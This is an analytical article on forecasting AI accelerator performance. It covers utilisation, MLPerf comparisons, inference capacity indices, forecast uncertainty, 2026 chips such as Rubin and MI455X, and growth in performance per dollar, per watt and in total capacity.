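According to its technical report, DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.66 million GPU-hours, using 37 billion parameters per token. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the run took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or about 340 TFLOP/s per GPU. That is 17% of the H800's FP8 peak and 35% of its BF16 peak. Using the BF16 peak would make the run look much like the others in the table and hide how little of the FP8 peak it reached. The estimate leaves out some of the arithmetic for processing context, so the true figures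 are slightly higher.

Whether utilisation rose or fell across the 16-bit runs depends on which run the comparison starts from. It roughly doubled in the four years from GPT-3 to Llama, which would turn a 2.3-year doubling time for peak performance into about 1.5 years for delivered performance. From PaLM to Llama it fell slightly, which would lengthen the doubling time to about 2.8 years. The runs also differ in model, chip and cluster size. Meta's own utilisation fell from 43% to 41% when it went from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that utilisation rose about 1.1× a year, but its estimate covers only 22 models. There is no good evidence that utilisation has fallen steadily in 16-bit training.

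Published runs probably overstate typical utilisation. Pedersen and colleagues found that training utilisation across a group of NVIDIA's internal clusters averaged about 20% over two weeks, below the 35–50% the company considers healthy. They had utilisation data for only about a fifth of the workloads, so this average may not represent the whole fleet.

Self-reported figures can also be wrong. One training job on 288 GPUs had a reported utilisation of 54%, among the highest in the fleet, but hardware counters showed 26%. The training software had miscounted the operations in an unusual model design. Such errors could make utilisation appear to rise over time as model designs become more complicated. Across 608 production jobs, the correlation between reported utilisation and the hardware estimate was 0.78.

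### Testing for drift with MLPerf Training

MLPerf Training, a set of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a fixed quality. Comparing two chip generations on the same benchmark, with the same number of chips, shows how much of the gain in peak performance reaches users. If the measured speedup is smaller than the peak gain, utilisation has fallen.

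The comparison has to account for software improvements. When the H100 first appeared in MLPerf Training in November 2022, NVIDIA reported that it was up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 had been in its first round. By then, better software had made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast as it had been in that round. If both maximum speedups are for the same benchmark, the H100 was about 2.7 times as fast as an A100 with up-to-date software.

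The next table compares NVIDIA's reported MLPerf gains with the gains in dense peak performance. The two Blackwell rows are for pretraining the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The third column is based on the shortest number format that NVIDIA used on each chip.

| Chips compared | Peak gain, 16-bit | Peak gain, shortest format used | MLPerf gain per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100 (November 2022) | 3.2× | 6.3×, FP16 to FP8 | about 2.7× |
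| H100 to GB200 (June 2025) | 2.5× | 2.5×, FP8 on both | 2.2× |
| H100 to GB300 (November 2025) | 2.5× | about 7×, FP8 to FP4 | over 4× |

From the H100 to the GB200, the measured gain was 12% smaller than the peak gain. If a new generation arrived every two years and each fell short by the same 12%, a peak doubling time of 2.3 years would become a delivered doubling time of 2.9 years. But the H100 had been on the market for more than two years by the time of this comparison, so its software had had time to mature. NVIDIA's results for training GPT-3 on 512 H100s improved by up to 27% in the year to June 2024 without a change of chip. A similar improvement on the GB200 would more than make up the shortfall.

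Comparing both generations on the same day therefore tends to understate the new chip's progress, while comparing each chip's first results overstates it, because the newer chip also benefits from general software advances. A fairer test would compare the two at the same age, but with the older chip rerun on current software so that those advances help both.

The GB300 row shows a much larger gap. Moving to FP4 raised the peak about sevenfold over the H100's FP8 rate, while training became a little over four times as fast. Part of the model still runs in longer formats, as in NVIDIA's other FP4 training. The lowest-precision rule therefore overstates progress in training even when developers adopt the new format. The 16-bit peak rose only 2.5×, so it understates that progress.

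NVIDIA's engineers tuned these results for a public contest. A laboratory with a new model and less time to optimise may at first get lower performance from a new chip.

### Inference capacity has outgrown peak performance

Software changes results even faster in inference. NVIDIA raised the throughput of the DeepSeek-R1 language model 2.7-fold in six months on the same GB300 systems, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*. The gain was in one test scenario of MLPerf Inference, a companion to the training benchmark.

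Differences between generations can be larger still. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026), a continuously updated benchmark from SemiAnalysis, reports that a 72-GPU GB300 rack delivered up to 65 times the inference performance per GPU of an H100 baseline in FP8, although the GPU's FP8 peak rose only about 2.5-fold. The 65-fold gain is a maximum for favourable settings and should not be used to estimate a trend, but it shows that a datasheet peak may predict little of the gain in inference performance.

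Epoch AI introduced its Inference Performance Index in November 2026 to capture such differences. The index compares chips by their memory and their communication with other chips as well as by FLOP/s (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Epoch AI combines the index with its estimates of chip sales to track the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a long task by calling tools and reading the results.

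Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year, while peak 8-bit compute grew 2.6× (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Both totals include growth in the number of chips, so dividing one by the other removes most of that effect. Inference capacity per unit of peak 8-bit performance rose about 1.8-fold, which is the kind of upward drift described in the opening formula. At 0.8 doublings a year, this drift is faster than the growth in peak performance estimated by either Epoch AI or MIT.

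Agentic work depends heavily on memory, which probably explains much of the difference. In *AgentX* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents with contexts of up to a million tokens, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra found that chips could reuse stored results for more than 95% of the context. This saves arithmetic, but the chip still has to hold the results and read them for each new token. A chip with more and faster memory can therefore serve more agents even if its peak arithmetic speed is unchanged.

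The supply of memory bandwidth has grown at a similar pace. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the total bandwidth of the AI chips shipped grew 4.1× a year. Faster links also matter, since NVIDIA now connects 72 GPUs in a rack, up from eight in a server.

One year is too short to establish a trend in the index. Buyers were moving from Hopper servers to Blackwell racks during that year, and a change like that may not happen every year. The result also depends on the workload. An index built for short questions and answers would give less weight to memory for long contexts and might have grown more slowly.

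### Why researchers still use peak figures

Measured performance seems closer to what users care about than peak performance, but it varies too much between workloads for any single measurement to represent a chip. In the AI workloads that Zand and colleagues ran, the B300 was between 0.12 and 1.21 times as fast as the B200. It was faster on ViT-Large but only about an eighth as fast on their weather-forecasting model, so a trend based on one workload could show either progress or decline.

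Peak figures exist for every chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues chose them because benchmarks vary widely and no AI benchmark covers GPUs from 2007 to 2025. For example, a 2007 GPU could not run Llama 3.1, and an image-recognition network from that time would use little of a B300's capacity. Peak figures also let researchers study arithmetic and memory separately, whereas a benchmark mixes them. Epoch AI calls operations per second the most useful single metric for AI chips but warns that real performance can differ from it.

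Software updates can also change a chip's measured performance but not its peak. Keeping a measured trend comparable therefore requires testing old chips again after updates, and few laboratories keep ten-year-old hardware for this purpose.

A large difference in peak performance can also be informative even when the ratio is inaccurate. The B200's FP64 peak is about 30 times the B300's. When Zand and colleagues tested a physics program that needs FP64, the main calculation ran 16 times as fast on the B200 as on the B300. A buyer relying on the datasheets would have overestimated the gap by almost a factor of two but still chosen the right chip for this program.

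For training in an unchanged number format, a forecaster can apply the peak trend with constant utilisation, then test how the result changes if utilisation rises or falls by several per cent a year. Forecasts for a new format need a speedup measured for that format, such as the fourfold gain for FP4 in MLPerf. Inference forecasts should account separately for memory bandwidth and the number of chips linked together, since the 8-bit peak alone implied growth of 2.6× in the past year, while agentic capacity grew 4.6×.

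## Using a doubling time to forecast

If a chip's peak performance is P₀ today and the doubling time is T years, the forecast for τ years from now is:

P = P₀ × 2^(τ/T)

NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra, released in August 2025, reaches 2.5 PFLOP/s in dense 16-bit arithmetic. Starting from that chip, the Epoch AI and MIT doubling times lead to very different forecasts:

| Doubling time | August 2030 | August 2035 | Growth over ten years | First chip with 25 PFLOP/s |
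|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 years | 11 PFLOP/s | 51 PFLOP/s | 20-fold | spring 2033 |
| 1.43 years | 28 PFLOP/s | 320 PFLOP/s | 127-fold | spring 2030 |

The faster forecast is 2.5 times the slower one after five years and more than six times after ten. To build a cluster with a total peak of 1,000 exaFLOP/s (10^21 FLOP/s) in 2030, a developer would need about 89,000 chips in the slower case and 35,000 in the faster.

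### Why a forecast is less certain than a slope

A confidence interval for the slope covers only errors in estimating past growth. Future growth can also differ from past growth, and over several years this matters much more. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) measures how large the resulting forecast errors tend to be.

Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a constant amount plus a random shock, and the next year starts from the resulting level, so shocks accumulate. An ordinary log-linear fit treats each deviation as temporary, which means that a chip 30% below the line should have a successor back on it. In the random-walk model, the typical error of a forecast is:

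typical error = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes in the logarithm, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used in the estimate. The τ term comes from future shocks. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated growth rate, and it is the larger of the two when the forecast covers more years than the past data.

Farmer and Lafond estimated K at 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for DRAM. These figures describe costs, so they are only a rough guide for peak performance. The next table uses the transistor value and 18 years of data, the span of the MIT study. Multiplying and dividing the central forecast by the factor shown gives the upper and lower ends of a 90% range. The middle column uses the standard error reconstructed earlier for the MIT slope.

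| Years ahead | Factor from slope error alone | Factor with yearly shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.13 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 1.29 | 5.2 |

A doubling time of 1.43 years gives a 2030 forecast of 28 PFLOP/s, with a range of about 10 to 81. A doubling time of 2.3 years gives 11 PFLOP/s, with a range of about 4 to 32. Each central forecast lies within the other's range, so one chip's performance in 2030 may not be enough to tell which rate was right.

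The true ranges could be wider. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also less predictable, with K roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement in the logarithm. For a doubling every 1.43 years, that gives a K of 0.39 and a five-year factor of 5.5 instead of 2.9. Good years also tend to follow good years in many of their series. Allowing for this in the transistor data raises the five-year factor from 2.9 to 3.3.

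AI chips seem to follow the opposite pattern. After a large jump, the record often rises only a little or not at all, because makers release a new flagship design only about every two years. K is about 0.4 in Epoch AI's year-end records since 2017, but much of that variation cancels out over a few years.

Farmer and Lafond tested their random-walk method on the records of 53 technologies. At past dates in each record, they fitted the previous five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead. The method was more accurate on average than a fitted trend line, especially over short periods. This favors starting a hardware forecast from the latest chip's actual performance. Blackwell Ultra is 17% below the line fitted earlier to five NVIDIA flagships, so starting on that line would make every later forecast a fifth higher.

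The test is also biased towards continued progress. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, whose costs had not fallen significantly over the full record. A forecaster in the past could not have known which trends would fail, so the measured errors probably understate the risk that a trend stops.

A common alternative is Wright's law, which predicts cost from the total number of units produced instead of the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two methods usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. Switching to production data is therefore unlikely to remove much of the uncertainty.

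### A test on the chips of 2026

The two newest flagships, NVIDIA's Rubin and AMD's MI455X, allow a check over four years. By December 2026, NVIDIA was shipping more than 1,000 Rubin racks a month, according to 박's *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (2026). AMD launched the MI455X in July and planned to ship its Helios racks by the end of September, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026). In November, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, expected deployments to rise markedly in the fourth quarter, according to Sina's *AMD苏姿丰：Helios机架已落地五大AI巨头 第四季度将启动交付放量* (2026).

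The forecasts below start from the H100 in September 2022 and run to September 2026. The FP32 forecasts use Epoch AI's current doubling time of 2.8 years and its 2023 estimate of 2.3 years. The rates for the new chips are official figures from NVIDIA and AMD.

| Arithmetic | H100 | Slower forecast | Faster forecast | Rubin | MI455X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, matrix, dense | 990 TFLOP/s | 3,300 (2.3 years) | 6,900 (1.43 years) | 4,000 | 5,000 |
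| FP32, vector | 67 TFLOP/s | 180 (2.8 years) | 220 (2.3 years) | 130 | 315 |

Both chips' 16-bit performance falls between the forecasts. Rubin is 21% above the slower forecast and 42% below the faster one. Measured from the H100, the doubling time is 2.0 years for Rubin and 1.7 years for the MI455X. Dating both chips three months later would add only about 0.1 years to each doubling time.

This test is not fully independent, because both research groups fitted their rates to data that include chips released after the H100. Starting from Blackwell Ultra avoids most of that overlap but leaves only 13 months to test. From that starting point, the slower rate gives 3.5 PFLOP/s by the end of September 2026 and the faster one gives 4.3. Rubin is again between them, and the MI455X is above both. The evidence best supports the reading that flagship performance is growing faster than Epoch AI's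 rate for all chips and, over four years, more slowly than MIT's long-run rate.

Both FP32 forecasts are too high for Rubin and too low for the MI455X. Rubin's vector rate is about twice the H100's, which implies a doubling time of 4.2 years. The MI455X's is 4.7 times the H100's, but AMD's earlier chips were already ahead of the H100. The MI300X had an FP32 vector peak of about 160 TFLOP/s in December 2023, and AMD lists 157 for the MI355X, so AMD's peak was flat for a generation before doubling in 2026.

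MIT's 32-bit trend gives a closer forecast for NVIDIA because the trend switches to TF32 on the matrix units. Doubling every 1.67 years, the H100's 495 TFLOP/s would have reached 2,600 by September 2026, while Rubin peaks at 2,000. AMD lists no TF32 rate for the MI455X, and the chip's FP32 rate is 315 TFLOP/s on both its matrix and vector units, so the same forecast would overestimate it eightfold.

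### The 2022 forecast of GPU limits

A doubling time alone doesn't show when growth will end, so Hobbhahn and Besiroglu tried in 2022 to calculate the level at which GPU performance would stop improving. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* describes their model, which they fitted to data on 1,948 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021. Transistor size and the number of cores explained 95% of the variation in FP32 vector performance.

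The model extends both trends until they reach physical limits. Transistors stop shrinking first, at a size Hobbhahn and Besiroglu placed mostly between 0.7 and 3 nanometres. Designers can still fit more cores on a chip by using fewer transistors for each. The historical minimum was about 600,000 transistors per core, or 2.4 million for GPUs used in machine learning. Performance stops growing when the number of transistors per core can fall no further. The median dates for reaching the two limits were 2030 and 2033. The researchers expected the plateau to begin between 2027 and 2035, at 100 to 1,000 TFLOP/s.

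The chips of 2026 are already inside that range. Rubin's 130 TFLOP/s is near the bottom, and the MI455X's 315 is almost exactly in the middle on a logarithmic scale. A final plateau below 315 TFLOP/s is no longer possible, which rules out the lower half of the forecast on that scale. At the model's doubling time for top GPUs, 2.69 years, AMD would pass 1,000 TFLOP/s in early 2031, well before the latest date for the plateau. The H100's 990 TFLOP/s of 16-bit matrix performance doesn't count against the forecast, which excludes matrix units.

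The new chips reached these rates partly by combining multiple dies, whereas the model assumes that future GPUs will be roughly the same size as those of 2022. Rubin has two large dies that each contribute 65 TFLOP/s, slightly less than the H100's single die did four years earlier. According to Chips and Cheese's *AMD’s Instinct MI455X*, the MI455X has eight compute dies in one package, which works out to 39 TFLOP/s per die.

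Hobbhahn and Besiroglu expected little from larger GPUs, citing Pollack's rule that performance grows with the square root of chip area. That rule describes processors that run one task at a time, but peak GPU performance adds up across dies, and Blackwell's second die roughly doubled it. The researchers also argued that larger GPUs would not improve performance per dollar, which still holds if the price rises with the amount of silicon.

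### Which sources of growth can repeat

A forecaster can judge an extrapolated growth rate by considering what would have to produce it. In the 2022 dataset, the number of transistors on a GPU doubled every 2.7 years, partly because dies got larger. The average die area roughly doubled over a decade, so transistor density doubled only about every 3.7 years.

| Source of growth | Past contribution | Prospects |
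|---|---|---|
| Denser transistors | one doubling every 3.7 years or so | can continue, but physical limits are approaching |
| Faster clocks | very little since 2010 | small gains |
| Larger dies | average area doubled in a decade | about 5% left between the H100's 814 mm² and the 858 mm² limit |
| More dies per package | one doubling for NVIDIA, with Blackwell | can repeat, with more silicon, power and cost each time |
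| More power per chip | 8.6% a year for NVIDIA's best | can continue while datacenters can supply and cool the chips |
| Matrix units | a one-time gain of 4 to 8 times, then a growing lead over vector units | the switch cannot repeat, though designers can still give them more space |
| Shorter number formats | up to one doubling per halving of length | at most two halvings left below four bits, and no gain at 16 bits |

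Performance gains now depend heavily on the amount of silicon, as a comparison of the H100 with the MI455X shows. The MI455X has 320 billion transistors, four times the H100's 80 billion, and its clock is 1.3 times as fast as that of the H100's matrix units. Together these differences account for the whole fivefold gain in dense 16-bit performance, with no increase in the arithmetic done per transistor in each cycle. The comparison is rough because the chips come from different makers, but ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* also attributes much of the MI455X's gain over its predecessor to extra transistors.

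If transistor density doubles every 3.7 years and nothing else changes, peak performance would rise from Blackwell Ultra's 2.5 PFLOP/s to 6.4 PFLOP/s by August 2030. Doubling the number of dies as well would give about 13 PFLOP/s, slightly more than the 11 PFLOP/s implied by Epoch AI's rate. Reaching the 28 PFLOP/s implied by MIT's rate would take another doubling, from still more dies, a faster clock or a larger share of the chip for matrix units.

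Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the growth rates they estimated will continue, but describe specialised circuits as a way to keep improving performance "at least temporarily". Chipmakers' roadmaps are more optimistic, but release dates can change. In July 2026, NVIDIA stated that its roadmap was intact, but Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, noted that Huang had not addressed rumours of a delay to NVIDIA's next rack design, Kyber NVL144, from 2027 to 2028. If the chip in that rack were twice as fast as Rubin in 16-bit arithmetic, the doubling time measured from the H100 would be 1.7 years for a September 2027 release and 2.0 years for a release a year later.

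Roadmaps also increasingly describe racks instead of chips. *The Rackscale AI System Roadmaps That AMD Is Using To Chase Money* (Morgan, 2026) describes AMD's roadmap this way. The company's previous systems linked eight MI355X chips, while Helios links 72 MI455Xs. Dense 16-bit performance therefore rose 18-fold per system in one generation, from 20 to 360 PFLOP/s, but only doubled per chip. A forecaster should divide a system's performance by its number of chips before comparing it with a chip trend.

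### Performance per dollar for budgets

A developer with a fixed budget needs to know how much performance a dollar will buy. Performance per dollar has grown more slowly than performance per chip because prices have risen. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that launch prices of NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs rose 14.8% a year, and 22.7% a year when counting only the best GPU of each year. Across all the GPUs, dense 16-bit performance per dollar grew 41% a year, while performance per chip grew 62%. At 41% a year, a fixed budget would buy 5.5 times as much performance after five years. A forecaster who mistakenly used the 62% rate would expect 11 times as much.

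These prices are uncertain because NVIDIA rarely publishes them for its top chips and large customers negotiate their own. The MIT researchers had to leave about a third of their GPUs out of the price analysis.

Epoch AI avoids the problem of rarely sold chips by weighting each chip by its sales. It divides the total performance of the chips sold in each quarter by the total spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew 49% a year (90% interval: 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. At that rate, it would grow 7.3-fold over five years, with a range of 4.7-fold to 12.6-fold based on the interval.

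Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. A line fitted to growth this uneven can be steeper than the overall change. Between the first and last quarters, performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, or 40% a year. The data cover twelve quarters and only one major change of generation, so the interval probably understates the uncertainty about the next five years.

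Epoch AI's average combines the prices customers pay for NVIDIA chips, which include NVIDIA's profit, with the prices Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners for their own chips. Google's TPU v6e therefore appears to offer 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as NVIDIA's GB300, but an outside customer renting the TPU would not get the full advantage. The prices also exclude servers, networking and electricity, which a budget forecast has to include.

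### Performance per watt for power limits

According to NVIDIA, a site with a fixed electricity supply of 100 megawatts can run 40,000 Rubin GPUs, with a combined dense 16-bit peak performance of 160 exaFLOP/s. That is 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the power used by the rest of the site. The next table shows what the same power would support five years later at the growth rates reported earlier.

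| Growth rate applied | Per year | Site peak after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per watt, whole supercomputers | 34% | 690 exaFLOP/s |
| Performance per watt, leading chips | 40% | 860 exaFLOP/s |
| Performance per watt, NVIDIA's best GPUs | 55% | 1,400 exaFLOP/s |
| Peak performance per chip, MIT | 62% | 1,800 exaFLOP/s |

The last row shows a mistake that is easy to make. It keeps the number of chips at 40,000, which assumes that future chips will use no more power than Rubin. If power per chip instead grows 8.6% a year, as it has for NVIDIA's best GPUs, the site will be able to power only about 26,000 chips after five years. The rate for whole supercomputers suits this question best because it includes cooling and other equipment.

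### Chips sold for total capacity

Recent growth in the world's total AI computing capacity has come more from adding chips than from making each chip faster. Total capacity has recently grown 3.3-fold a year, according to the AI Index. If performance per chip grew 36% a year, the number of chips in use must have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Even if performance per chip grew 62% a year, the number of chips must have roughly doubled each year.

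A capacity forecast should multiply each chip model's unit sales by its peak performance. Rubin shipments of 1,000 racks a month come to 72,000 GPUs, or 288 exaFLOP/s in dense 16-bit arithmetic, equal to about 290,000 H100s. A year at this pace would add about 3,500 exaFLOP/s without any improvement in the chip.

Sales measure additions to capacity, not capacity in use. Some chips wait months for a building or a power connection, and others wear out or go out of service. Epoch AI gives both as reasons its sales figures can differ from active capacity. Forecasting capacity in use therefore requires assumptions about installation delays and chip lifespans.

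### Counting each gain only once

Forecasters often multiply a hardware trend by separate factors for number formats, better software and utilisation. If the trend already includes one of those gains, they count it twice.

| Trend used | Gains already included | Terms that can still be added |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit matrix peak since 2017 | transistors, dies, power, better matrix units | shorter formats, change in utilisation |
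| MIT's 16-bit series since 2007 | also the switch to matrix units | shorter formats, change in utilisation |
| Peak in the shortest format | also shorter formats | change in utilisation |
| Measured speed or cost on a workload | also software, memory and links between chips | only changes outside the measurement |

For example, a forecaster might use the MIT rate and then multiply by 8 for the advantage of matrix units over FP32. This would add three doublings that are already in the trend. At 1.43 years each, they would bring the forecast forward by more than four years.

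Epoch AI's performance per dollar needs more care because it multiplies each chip's rate by the number of bits in the number format, as the export rules do. A forecaster can divide the result by the bit length of the format a developer will use, but should not then adjust again for lower precision.

Even that conversion can overestimate 16-bit performance for the newest chips. Epoch AI reports that the GB300 has roughly 200 times the P100's bit-weighted performance but only about 120 times its dense 16-bit peak. The larger ratio probably reflects the GB300's unusually fast FP4 units. Those units don't help a developer who trains in 16 bits, so part of the 49% annual growth would not apply.

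Makers' comparisons of whole systems combine still more gains. NVIDIA projects that Rubin can train a ten-trillion-parameter model in a month with a quarter as many GPUs as the GB200 would need. The dense 16-bit peak of each GPU rose only 1.6-fold, so the remaining factor of 2.5 must come from shorter formats, memory, faster links or software. A forecast that uses the fourfold gain already includes these improvements and should not add separate terms for them. A forecast that needs separate terms, for example to test a slower move to FP4, should start from the 1.6-fold gain and support each added term with its own evidence.
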